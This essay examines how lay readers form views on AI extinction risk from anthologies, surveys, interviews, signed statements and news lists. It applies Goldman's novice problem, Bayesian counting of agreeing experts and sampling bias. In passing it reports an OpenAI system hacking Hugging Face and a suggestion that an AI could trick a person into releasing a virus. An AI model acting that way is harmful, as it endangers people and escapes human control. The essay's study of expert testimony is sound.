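# How lay readers form views on AI risk from collections of expert opinion

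## Collections of expert opinion on AI risk and the people who read them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Nobody can run an experiment to test whether this will happen, and the arguments about it draw on machine learning, computer security, biology and philosophy. People without training in those subjects tend to rely on experts' opinions, which they often read in a collection of expert opinion, meaning any publication that presents the views of several experts side by side. Lay readers, who have no specialist training in AI, cannot check the experts' claims directly.

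### Kinds of collection

An early anthology is *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), for which the literary agent John Brockman put that question to scientists, writers and artists on his website, Edge. He published 186 responses, averaging about 700 words each. The contributors included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, as well as the musician Brian Eno and the novelist Douglas Coupland. Brockman introduced the question with Stephen Hawking's recent warning that full AI could end the human race, so he had raised the possibility of extinction before anyone responded. His later book *Possible Minds* (2019) has 25 essays that start from a 1950 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Most of the essayists advised caution, and several put human-level AI two to four decades away.

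Interview series let the compiler ask follow-up questions. For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford asked 23 people for the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50 percent likely. Five declined to answer, and only two of the other 18 would guess on the record, according to results put online by the publisher, Packt. The technologist Ray Kurzweil guessed 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks guessed 2200. The average was 2099, according to Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI*. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, has since gathered its own expert interviews. Ford's book and Brockman's two are now mainly of historical interest. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whom Ford interviewed, has since said that what he expected in decades or centuries may arrive in a few years.

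Surveys combine individual experts' answers into percentages. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) gave general readers the results of one poll of the most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected that machines able to do most human jobs would arrive this century but thought it very difficult to say when. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts polled thousands of researchers who had published at machine-learning conferences. A signed statement, such as the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023), is a single text that many people sign. For a synthesis report, a panel reviews the published research and agrees on a joint assessment. The main example on AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs.

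The shortest collections are news articles that list quotations. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presented nine experts with similar warnings. The same week, International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quoted Coxon, Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of the article's ten paragraphs covers both critics and a finding from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that the systems now in use cannot take control of humanity.

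Collections differ in what views an expert must hold to be included. For *How worried should we be about artificial intelligence?*, Illing (2018) asked 17 engineers, physicists and social scientists that question, and one answered that he was more excited than anxious. In *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) shared a list by the blogger Scott Alexander, who said he included only prestigious researchers who had made strong statements supporting some view about extreme risk or a near-term singularity (a runaway acceleration of technology).

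### The novice's problem

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one of two rival experts over the other while remaining a novice. A novice in his sense has no opinions in the experts' domain, or none that he trusts enough to use. Goldman compares him with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how well each one sees.

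Intellectual experts are harder to check, because much of their argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot determine. Novices don't understand some of these statements, and cannot assess others even when they do understand them. For example, lay readers can understand the claim that "present methods of controlling AI will fail on systems smarter than their makers", but they have no way to check it. Even a reader who accepted every premise could not tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

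Readers are left with indirect evidence, for which Goldman lists five sources: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The table matches these sources to each kind of collection in its usual form.

| Kind of collection | Arguments | Agreement | Appraisals, credentials | Interests | Track records |
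|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthology | Yes, at essay length | No; the editor picks the contributors | Short biographies | If a contributor discloses them | Rarely |
| Interview series | Yes, with follow-up questions | No | Introductions | If the interviewer asks | If the interviewer asks |
| Survey | No | Yes, its main product | Only as a condition of entry | Rarely | No |
| Signed statement | No | One side only | Names and posts | Employers, where listed | No |
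| Synthesis report | Yes, with references | On whatever the panel could accept | Membership of the panel | If members declare them | Rarely |
| News list | A sentence or two each | No | Titles and prizes | Sometimes | Rarely |

Novices learn more from how experts respond to each other than from the content of their arguments. If one expert rebuts all of her rival's evidence and the rival never offers a rebuttal in return, a novice may take this as a sign that she has greater expertise, even though he cannot judge the rebuttals themselves. Goldman warns that quickness and polish can give the same impression without the expertise. Readers can only see these signs in an exchange, and the Edge contributors answered Brockman's question separately. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* is closer to an exchange. In it, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures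 Project, a forecasting group, suggests that an AI system could trick a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, objects that one component out of place makes the whole assembly collapse. But the journalist paired their comments, and a reader who sees only one objection cannot tell how the argument would have continued.

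Counting heads looks simpler, and Goldman uses Bayes's theorem (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence) to show why it is not. Let H be the disputed claim and X an expert who believes it. The weight of X's opinion as evidence is the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply that ratio by another:

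P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If expert Y believes whatever expert X believes about a claim H, Y's probability of agreeing with X is 1 whether H is true or false. The ratio of these probabilities is therefore 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y adopts X's opinions only 80 percent of the time, provided the rate is the same for true and false opinions. Y's agreement counts only if Y was more likely to agree with X about a truth than about a falsehood, for example because Y ran a separate experiment or searched X's reasoning for flaws. Suppose X is twice as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false. A reader who starts at 50 percent should move to 67 percent on learning that X believes H. Learning that an equally reliable expert reached the same view independently should move the reader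 to 80 percent, while learning that a follower of X agrees should leave the reader at 67 percent.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle behind this result and holds that the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. He agrees, however, that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. Counts of expert opinion can also conflict, which leaves a lay reader choosing between surveys instead of between experts, and hardly better off. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of AI researchers for its dates, then ran his own survey and argued that its results refuted Bostrom's. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, replied that the book owed its impact to its explanation of the danger.

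In Goldman's account, credentials are also a form of agreement, because institutions certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the institutions accept. Hinton's Nobel Prize is therefore good evidence that other scientists rate his past work highly, but no evidence that they share his view that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate".

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, a round-up by the news agency AFP, gives readers evidence about interests in AI. It reports that observers expect Anthropic and OpenAI to sell shares to the public soon, and that some sceptics think frightening warnings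 make the technology look powerful and worth investing in. A bias common to a whole field is much harder for a novice to spot, since every other expert he might consult shares it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. Some AI forecasts can be checked this way. Kurzweil's date is three years away, and Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) records Brooks's retort that machines will by then be only as smart as a mouse. This kind of check doesn't work for forecasts of extinction, because nobody could use the confirmation, and a 10 percent estimate is compatible with either outcome. In a related complaint, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be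 open to disproof. Someone compiling expert opinion can only partly get around the problem, by reporting how the same people's earlier, more modest forecasts turned out.

Reading these signs also takes some expertise, since a novice who could tell independent researchers from followers would already know the field fairly well. Goldman concedes that the novice's situation is often daunting and ends by asking what kinds of intermediary might help. People who compile collections of expert opinion are intermediaries of this kind.

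### How expert statements reach people who never open the original

Goldman notes that a novice may know the experts' arguments only from a second-hand account in the press. Press coverage of the Edge essays shows how much such an account can depend on the newspaper. Judging by the press clippings that Edge reproduced, *El Mundo* in Madrid picked four contributors, *La Nación* in Buenos Aires six and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in Munich nine. Of the 18 people they presented, only the psychologist Steven Pinker appeared in two of the newspapers. Bostrom, the contributor most closely associated with existential risk, appeared only in *El Mundo*.

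Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied the wider process using Twitter data from 2007 to 2018, looking for when users began to associate AI with risk to a significant degree. They applied the social amplification of risk, a framework that Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988 to explain why some hazards alarm the public far more, or far less, than expert assessments would suggest. In this framework, scientists, journalists, officials and acquaintances pass on news of a hazard, and each can make the hazard seem more or less serious. The public's reaction then has secondary effects, such as demands for regulation. Neri and Cozman found that the image of AI risk was mostly one of existential risk, that it became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, and that it came from experts taking public positions rather than from an actual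 disaster. They count the founding of new institutes and a White House policy initiative among the secondary effects.

The timing fits what people wrote then. In December 2014 the World Economic Forum article described the media as buzzing over remarks by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and over a new book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Five months later, Krakovna was still offering readers the views of AI researchers as a corrective. "Expert" in this finding therefore has to include prominent people from outside the field.

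The study supports the claim that experts' statements set the terms in which Twitter users discussed AI risk. It gives weaker support to claims about what the public believed, because Twitter users don't represent the whole population and a tweet that mentions AI and extinction together may be a joke. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that they would need a network analysis to reconstruct how the message spread, and they leave to later work how news outlets framed the risk and why lay users amplified it. *Tweeting AI* (2017), a separate comparison of lay and expert users, collected 2.3 million tweets through four hashtags, so it missed people who wrote about AI without using them. Fiction may also have made people more receptive to the idea of AI risk. In *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Neri later discussed comics, television and film alongside Hawking and Musk.

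The part about disasters is now the most dated. In September 2026, both AFP and CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported the new warnings alongside a real incident, in which an OpenAI system hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Experts still started the wave of warnings. Zeteo's copy of Coxon's post shows 24.1 million views. Hubinger replied to Coxon in public and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. His figure then appeared in the International Business Times list, the AFP round-up, the Scripps article and the CBS report. Someone who read all four would have seen the same man's estimate four times. By Goldman's arithmetic, the last three repetitions add no evidence, though they may seem to.

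### Informing, confusing and persuading

A collection informs its readers if it gives them a more accurate picture of what experts think and why. It confuses them if it makes that picture less accurate or leads them to conclude that nothing can be known. The Reuters Institute (2026), in a journalists' guide to conflicting experts, calls the extreme form of that conclusion "epistemic nihilism", the view that no source of knowledge deserves trust. A collection persuades its readers if it changes their own beliefs about AI or what they want done about it.

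Goldman's distinction between a field's primary and secondary questions helps separate informing from persuasion. The primary questions here include whether AI will escape human control, while the secondary ones concern the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Informing, as defined here, improves readers' answers to the secondary questions. Persuasion changes their answer to a primary question or their wishes about policy. A reader who learns from Ford's book that experts' guesses for human-level AI range from 2029 to 2200, but still expects it in 2050, has been informed but not persuaded.

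The five-expert list can also have the opposite effect, convincing a reader that AI will probably kill everyone and that experts agree on this. He may understand the five experts' views correctly, but they were chosen for their alarm, so their views don't show what other experts think. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes prominent AI experts as ranging from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic, and argues that competing interpretations of AI have political consequences once they create coalitions and policy demands. A mistaken picture of expert opinion can therefore have effects well beyond the reader who holds it.

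A collection of expert opinion can reasonably persuade its readers. Someone who thought no serious scientist worried about extinction should change his mind somewhat on learning that Hinton and Bengio do. But that change shows only that the collection influenced him, and a list of invented quotations might have had the same effect.

The International Business Times Australia article includes Hinton's remark that anybody who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess. Readers who conclude that the percentages are guesses have understood Hinton correctly, though they can easily be mistaken for confused readers. They become confused if they go on to decide that the experts know nothing about the subject, because they have then dismissed the experts' reasons along with their numbers.

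## Choosing the experts, and how readers count them

Anyone who compiles expert opinion has to decide who counts as an expert, how to reach those people and whether to print their names. Each decision changes the mix of opinions in the collection. Readers often don't know what was decided, and experiments suggest that many wouldn't adjust for it even if they did.

### Who counts as an expert

Survey compilers often choose respondents who have published research on AI. This rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about risk, so it gives compilers little room to pick a result. But many AI papers are on narrower topics, such as making image recognition more accurate, and the researchers who wrote them may never have studied the arguments about extinction. Staff of AI companies may know about systems that outsiders haven't seen, but their employers have a stake in what they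 say. Social scientists, whom Illing included among his 17 respondents, know how earlier technologies affected institutions and economies, but few of them could judge a technical claim about training AI.

Safety specialists are the hardest group for a compiler to handle. They have usually studied the arguments more closely than anyone else, which is a strong reason to include them. But many of them took up the work because the arguments had already convinced them, much as most theologians believed in God before they studied theology. A poll of safety specialists alone would therefore find a lot of worry whether or not the worry is justified. A compiler has no neutral way to settle this, but can report safety specialists and other researchers separately so that readers see how far apart they are.

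Experts' views can also vary with their employer. Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey in which 25 percent of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the British public. Academics who study AI sided with the public, and were even more likely than the public to want companies to get the original creator's permission. The gap is small, but a collection drawn only from company staff would have presented their view as the view of AI experts. The researchers behind the survey complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of views among researchers.

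Printing names lets readers look up an expert's post, employer and past statements, which supply much of the indirect evidence that Goldman describes. Anonymity lets employees say things that might get them fired. In his resignation thread, which Zeteo reproduced, Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, collections of named quotations understate the alarm inside the companies. But readers can't check what he heard in private, and reticence could also have the opposite effect, since someone who thinks the warnings are overblown may not want to contradict worried colleagues on camera.

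### How three collections found their experts

A compiler can issue an open call, which anyone eligible may answer, or draw people at random from a sampling frame, which is a list of everyone eligible. Only random sampling gives each eligible person a known chance of selection. Many compilers do something in between, and three collections from 2026 show how much their methods can vary.

Palisade Research put video interviews with current and former staff of AI companies on a website, frominside.ai, which the Czech technology site SMARTmania described. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), published through MIT, reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and members see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The online publication Cybernews ran a poll, whose results appeared in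 Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| | Palisade interviews | MIT Delphi study | Cybernews poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | People with two years in a relevant AI post, or three substantive contributions on AI governance and risk | Researchers who had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints |
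| How they got in | Palisade's own contacts | Invitations from a database, nominations by colleagues, a public self-nomination form and professional networks | Online, 1–9 October 2026; Playtech does not give the method |
| How many were approached | Not given by SMARTmania | 826 through the first two routes; unknown for the others | Not given by Playtech |
| How many took part | 22 recorded, 12 released at first | 272, of whom 214 finished all three rounds | 103 |

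Palisade admits in its FAQ that its sample is unrepresentative. According to SMARTmania, it says that the people who agreed to talk were mainly those with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. It also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. Only one of the 12 people in the released interviews had worked at Anthropic, and he had left. Until the other ten interviews appear, readers can see only part of this unrepresentative sample.

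None of this matters much if the interviews only need to show that some people inside the companies fear extinction, and why. That seems to have been roughly the aim. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post, describes the project as an attempt by worried people to address the public directly. A dozen interviews can show that such people exist but not how common they are, and readers may wrongly infer that they are common.

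The range of views in a collection also affects how each one comes across. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts it at 10 percent or more and calls that ridiculously high. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* observed that Nanda sounds almost like an optimist next to Irving, and that his figure nearly passes for the moderate position. He would sound alarmist in a collection where the other researchers expected no catastrophe.

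Saeri and colleagues used screening questions to enforce explicit entry rules for the MIT study. They defined expertise mainly as knowledge of the harms of AI, and counted an academic post only if it focused on AI governance or risk. A professor who builds AI systems and has never written about their dangers would have struggled to qualify. Saeri and colleagues call their panel AI risk specialists, and they concede that people who nominate themselves for such a study may worry more than other experts do.

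Of the 826 people invited through the first two routes, 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. If Saeri and colleagues counted everyone on the same basis, the other 109 of the 272 came through the public form or professional networks, for which there is no response rate. The panel had members in 37 countries, but 79 percent came from Europe or North America.

Members rated the severity of only those risks on which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own subject. The choice of raters may affect the ranking. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all members chose their top three concerns from the full list, but only twentieth of 24 when those who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. The two questions also differed in wording, so the comparison can't separate the effect of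 wording from the effect of who answered.

The study's best-known finding is that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took further measures. "Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. MIT's public page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, mentions national governments and professors at Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua in its description of the panel, and links to the paper for the full methodology. The list of institutions indicates the panel's standing but doesn't show who declined the invitation.

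The Cybernews poll had the broadest entry rule of the three and did not require an interest in risk. Its results were more mixed. According to Playtech, 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 9.7 percent expected an extremely negative effect. Asked for the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9 percent chose misuse by people and 20.4 percent chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. The entry rule may not explain all of the difference, because Cybernews and MIT asked different questions.

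The way a report words and combines poll results can also change the impression readers get. In the poll, 39.2 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and another 15.7 percent wanted to suspend it temporarily. Playtech put "almost 40 percent" in its headline, while Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, added the two groups together and reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Both figures are correct, but the poll had only 103 respondents. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true figure for the combined group could be between 45 and 65 percent. That margin doesn't account for any bias from who chose to reply.

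Playtech warns that its poll does not represent a consensus of the scientific community. It reports that 44 percent of respondents were in Europe, 26 percent in Asia and 21 percent in North America. By contrast, in a survey of 475 people that accompanied a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 53 percent of respondents were in North America and 67 percent worked in academia, according to The Decoder. News reports could describe either group as "AI researchers".

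### What a response rate can hide

Even a perfect sampling frame doesn't help if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose 2,000 of a field's 10,000 researchers, or 20 percent, are alarmed about AI, and a compiler writes to all 10,000. The alarmed researchers care more about the subject, so 15 percent of them reply, compared with 8.75 percent of the rest.

| | In the field | Reply rate | Replies |
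|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| Not alarmed | 8,000 | 8.75% | 700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

The compiler has 1,000 replies, a large number for such surveys, and 30 percent of them are alarmed. The headline "Three in ten AI researchers are alarmed" would overstate the true share by half. A real compiler couldn't detect the error from the replies alone, because they wouldn't know the two reply rates in the table.

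The general rule is simple when expressed in odds:

odds of alarm among replies = odds of alarm in the field × (reply rate of the alarmed / reply rate of the rest).

In the example, the odds in the field are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The ratio of the reply rates is 15 / 8.75, or about 1.71, so the odds among the replies are about 0.43, or 30 percent alarmed. The overall response rate doesn't appear in the formula. If both groups replied twice as often, the response rate would be 20 percent, as in the tracked part of the MIT study, and the alarmed share of replies would still be 30 percent. If both groups replied at a rate of 5 percent, the alarmed share of replies would match the field's 20 percent, apart from chance.

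A low response rate is still a reason for caution, because it leaves more room for error. In the example, the compiler knows only that 300 of the 10,000 researchers are alarmed and 700 are not. Without any assumption about the other 9,000, the share of alarmed researchers could be anywhere from 3 to 93 percent. The extremes are implausible, but they show how much the estimate depends on assuming that people who don't reply resemble those who do. The latest AI Impacts survey, in which about a tenth of those approached replied, depends on the same assumption.

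Non-response can make experts look either more or less alarmed than they are. Researchers who are tired of questions about extinction may ignore the invitation, which would inflate the alarmed share, but they may also reply to correct the record. Compilers can look for bias by comparing respondents with non-respondents on things they know about everyone, such as country, seniority and employer, or by checking whether people who replied only after a reminder gave different answers. These checks can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out, since two professors of the same age in the same country can hold opposite opinions about AI.

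### Do readers correct for selection?

A reader who knew all this could discount a collection accordingly. Experiments on other subjects suggest that many people don't.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Benjamin Enke (2020) gave participants a task with a known right answer, which was to estimate a quantity from a handful of numbers. Participants saw one number and made a rough guess. Which numbers they saw next depended on whether those numbers agreed with the guess, much as a news outlet might choose stories that suit its audience. Participants knew this rule, so they could have worked out roughly what the missing numbers looked like, but a substantial fraction averaged only the numbers they saw. Further versions of the experiment suggested that many of these people never thought of the missing numbers, and that the mistake became more common as the problem became more complex.

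The task involved no experts or arguments, which makes the result easier to interpret but less like reading about AI risk. Participants had no reason to distrust the numbers, whereas someone reading an alarming headline may be suspicious from the start. Still, the experiment shows that people can know how a selection was made and ignore it.

An older experiment is closer to Palisade's format. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980), in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias*, showed people a videotaped interview with a supposed prison guard, who came across as either humane or brutal. They told some viewers he was typical of guards, told others he was quite unlike most guards, and told the rest nothing about how typical he was. People who saw the humane guard then thought better of prison guards in general than people who saw the brutal one. Telling viewers that the guard was unusual did little to reduce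 the effect.

If interviews with AI researchers work the same way, a sentence in an FAQ won't stop viewers from generalising. They see and hear a person telling a story, but they have to apply the statistical warning themselves. Still, viewers in 1980 had little reason to hold firm views about prison guards. Someone who already knows that AI researchers disagree may find it easier to treat one of them as unusual.

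### Five witnesses or one

Selection determines which experts readers see, but readers also have to judge how strongly the experts' agreement supports a claim. By Goldman's likelihood ratios, an expert who only repeats another's view adds no evidence, so across several experts, the difference in evidence between followers and independent witnesses becomes large.

Suppose a reader starts with a 1 percent belief that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 99. Five experts then testify that it will. Each testimony, taken alone, would double the odds. If the five are independent, the reader should double the odds five times:

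1/99 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32/99, which is a probability of about 24 percent.

If all five are repeating one source, the reader has heard only one testimony:

1/99 × 2 = 2/99, which is a probability of about 2 percent.

The quotations could be identical in both cases. Real experts usually fall between the two. If the five had three independent sources among them, the reader should end up at about 7 percent.

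The warnings of September 2026 show how hard it is to tell which case applies. Two days after Coxon resigned, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Zeteo published its list the same day and credited Coxon with prompting the others to speak. But he may have prompted them without changing their minds. If Christiano reached his view from his own work, it counts as separate evidence even though he published it after Coxon's. The timing also creates a selection problem, because a viral warning prompts people who agree with it to speak, while many who disagree will say nothing.

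Experts' views can also depend on each other in ways that readers can't see from quotations. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Irving at both OpenAI and DeepMind. In an industry where people move between a few companies, two former colleagues may hold the same view because they sat in the same meetings, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

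Signed statements raise the problem on a larger scale. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They all endorsed one text that somebody else had probably written, so the number measures support for a request rather than 1,386 separate assessments of risk. Readers also can't tell how many colleagues saw the text and declined to sign. The comments that some signatories added reveal more about what individuals think. In one, a signatory warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

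A Delphi study deliberately makes experts' answers partly dependent on one another. In the second and third rounds, the MIT panel saw the distribution of everyone's earlier answers along with the reasons, and could revise their own. This helps people who misread a question or overlooked an argument, and anonymity removes some of the pressure to defer to famous colleagues. But when answers move closer together between rounds, a reader can't tell how much of the change came from good arguments and how much from people drifting towards the average. The first-round answers are the closest to independent opinions, so a compiler who wants to count how many experts hold a view should report them as well as the final ones.

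### Do readers notice shared sources?

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people distinguish independent agreement from repetition. Participants read news articles, most of them optimistic, about whether Japan's economy would improve. The optimistic articles each cited a different primary source for some participants and all cited the same one for others. Across four experiments, the two groups were equally confident in the optimistic forecast, even when participants had just said that agreement among several independent sources was more believable.

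By the arithmetic above, this is a serious mistake, and readers who saw Hubinger's estimate in several news items could make it too. But the participants may have had a good reason. Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, proposed that people weren't sure whether the different primary sources were independent, since several economists may all rely on the same government statistics. When Desai and colleagues made it clear that the sources had separate data, participants gave more weight to true consensus than to repetition. So people can tell the two apart, but they need to know where each expert's opinion came from.

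Mercier and Morin (2019) reviewed the wider experimental literature in *Majority Rules*. In these studies, people sometimes took account of the size of a majority and whether its members had formed their opinions independently, and sometimes ignored both. They were better at taking account of the members' competence and honesty, though fewer studies tested this. They also tended to give their own opinion too much weight relative to the majority's. Someone who reads five warnings with a shared origin may therefore change their view less than the five-witness calculation recommends, but as much as they would if the warnings were independent.

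Selection can also make the number of alarmed experts on a list uninformative, even if they formed their views independently. Suppose 20 percent of the 10,000 researchers would be alarmed if the danger were real, and 5 percent if it were not. A compiler looking for nine alarmed experts would have 2,000 candidates in the first case and 500 in the second, and would find nine either way. The list's existence therefore should not change a reader's mind, though the experts' arguments might. Learning which percentage is right would also change it. Knowing how many people the compiler approached would help readers estimate that percentage, so it matters more than the number quoted.

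### What to disclose, and whether it helps

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with people working in AI safety, is unusually frank about its limits, which helps readers see which conclusions not to draw. The compiler tells readers that everyone interviewed was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk, that the wording of the questions probably influenced the answers, and that up to a year passed between an interview and the write-up. In a section on how to read the post, the compiler also explains that it is one person's interpretation of loosely structured interviews and does not represent any wider group.

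Hamill and colleagues' viewers also had a warning like this, but it barely helped them. More direct help seems to work better. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked people to estimate a quantity from four reports that shared a source. The first report gave one computer's number, and each of the others gave the average of that number and a new one. If the first number is 100 and the three new ones are all 20, the reports are 100, 60, 60 and 60, which average 70, while the four underlying numbers average 40. Many participants neglected the overlap and gave the repeated number too much weight, although most had the mathematical skill to recover the original numbers. Their estimates improved considerably when the researchers drew their attention to the overlap and the underlying numbers.

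None of these experiments concerned AI, and a participant paid for a correct estimate concentrates harder than someone scrolling through the news. Still, the experiments together suggest that a compiler should make the correction for readers where possible instead of warning them that it is needed. If five of the quoted experts were responding to Coxon, the compiler can group them under his name. If two worked on the same team, the compiler can note that in their entries. The compiler can also give the original date and source of any estimate that has already appeared elsewhere.

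To judge the selection, readers need to know what made someone eligible, how the compiler found people, how many the compiler approached, how many took part and how many of those appear in the published version. They also need to know who paid for the collection and whether the compiler has taken a side, as Palisade did in its FAQ. If the compiler looked for people with a particular opinion, the title should reflect that. For example, "nine experts who fear extinction" is more accurate than "what nine experts think".

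These facts belong beside the main number, along with a mention of the people who did not reply. For the invented survey, the compiler could write: "We wrote to 10,000 researchers and 1,000 replied. Of those, 300 were alarmed. We do not know what the other 9,000 think." This is only two sentences longer than "30 percent of AI researchers are alarmed", and it tells readers about the 9,000, whom they might not otherwise have thought of.

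## How readers decide which experts to believe

Readers of a collection also have to decide how much to trust each person in it. Goldman describes five sources of evidence that a novice could reasonably use. Experiments show which signs people do use, and many readers overlook an expert's stake in being believed, which Goldman takes seriously.

### Competence, honesty and goodwill

*Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) presents a questionnaire that measures how much lay readers trust an expert they have just come across online. Participants in Germany read a blog post in which an invented scientist described his own experiment on a drug to improve mental performance. They then rated him on pairs of opposites, such as competent–incompetent and honest–dishonest. The ratings fell into three groups, much like the qualities Aristotle named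 in a persuasive speaker. Hendriks and colleagues called the groups expertise, integrity (honesty and fairness) and benevolence (concern for other people and society).

In the second sample, of 345 people, ratings of integrity and benevolence correlated at 0.71, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. Ratings of expertise and benevolence correlated at 0.52. Readers therefore tend to judge an expert's integrity and benevolence together, and expertise somewhat separately. Hendriks and colleagues dropped the pair impartial–partial because it did not fit any of the three groups, so their scale has no direct question about bias, which is an obvious worry about experts who work for AI companies.

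In a third study, 137 people read a short post about neurology and rated six people who might have written it. The table gives their average ratings out of 7.

| Possible author | Expertise | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student in his first two years | 3.80 | 4.62 | 4.45 |
| Internationally recognised professor of neurology | 6.37 | 4.99 | 5.01 |
| Neurologist who reportedly withheld findings that contradicted his own | 4.75 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
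| Neurologist who pledges to publish all his data | 5.90 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Neurologist accused of releasing a drug for profit without proper safety research | 4.74 | 2.41 | 1.88 |
| Neurologist who wants his research to help patients | 5.91 | 5.67 | 5.87 |

Doubts about an expert's character make readers doubt his competence much more than the reverse. Participants rated the student only 0.37 points below the professor for integrity. But they rated the neurologist accused of chasing profit 1.17 points below the public-spirited one for expertise, although both were research neurologists at a university. Similarly, someone who hears that an AI researcher is hyping his company's product may also doubt that he understands the technology.

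Hendriks and colleagues included no neutral author, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of each gap came from the bad description and how much from the good one. Each participant also saw all six authors, which encourages comparison. The participants were mostly young and highly educated.

### How a critic's field and stake affect trust

Readers of a collection often see one expert contradict another. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested whether a critic's credentials change what readers think of the scientist being criticized. They wrote 16 news items of about 50 words each, using real headlines from *Nature* and *Science*. In each item, a scientist made a claim in their own field, and a second expert of the same rank called the findings debatable without giving a reason.

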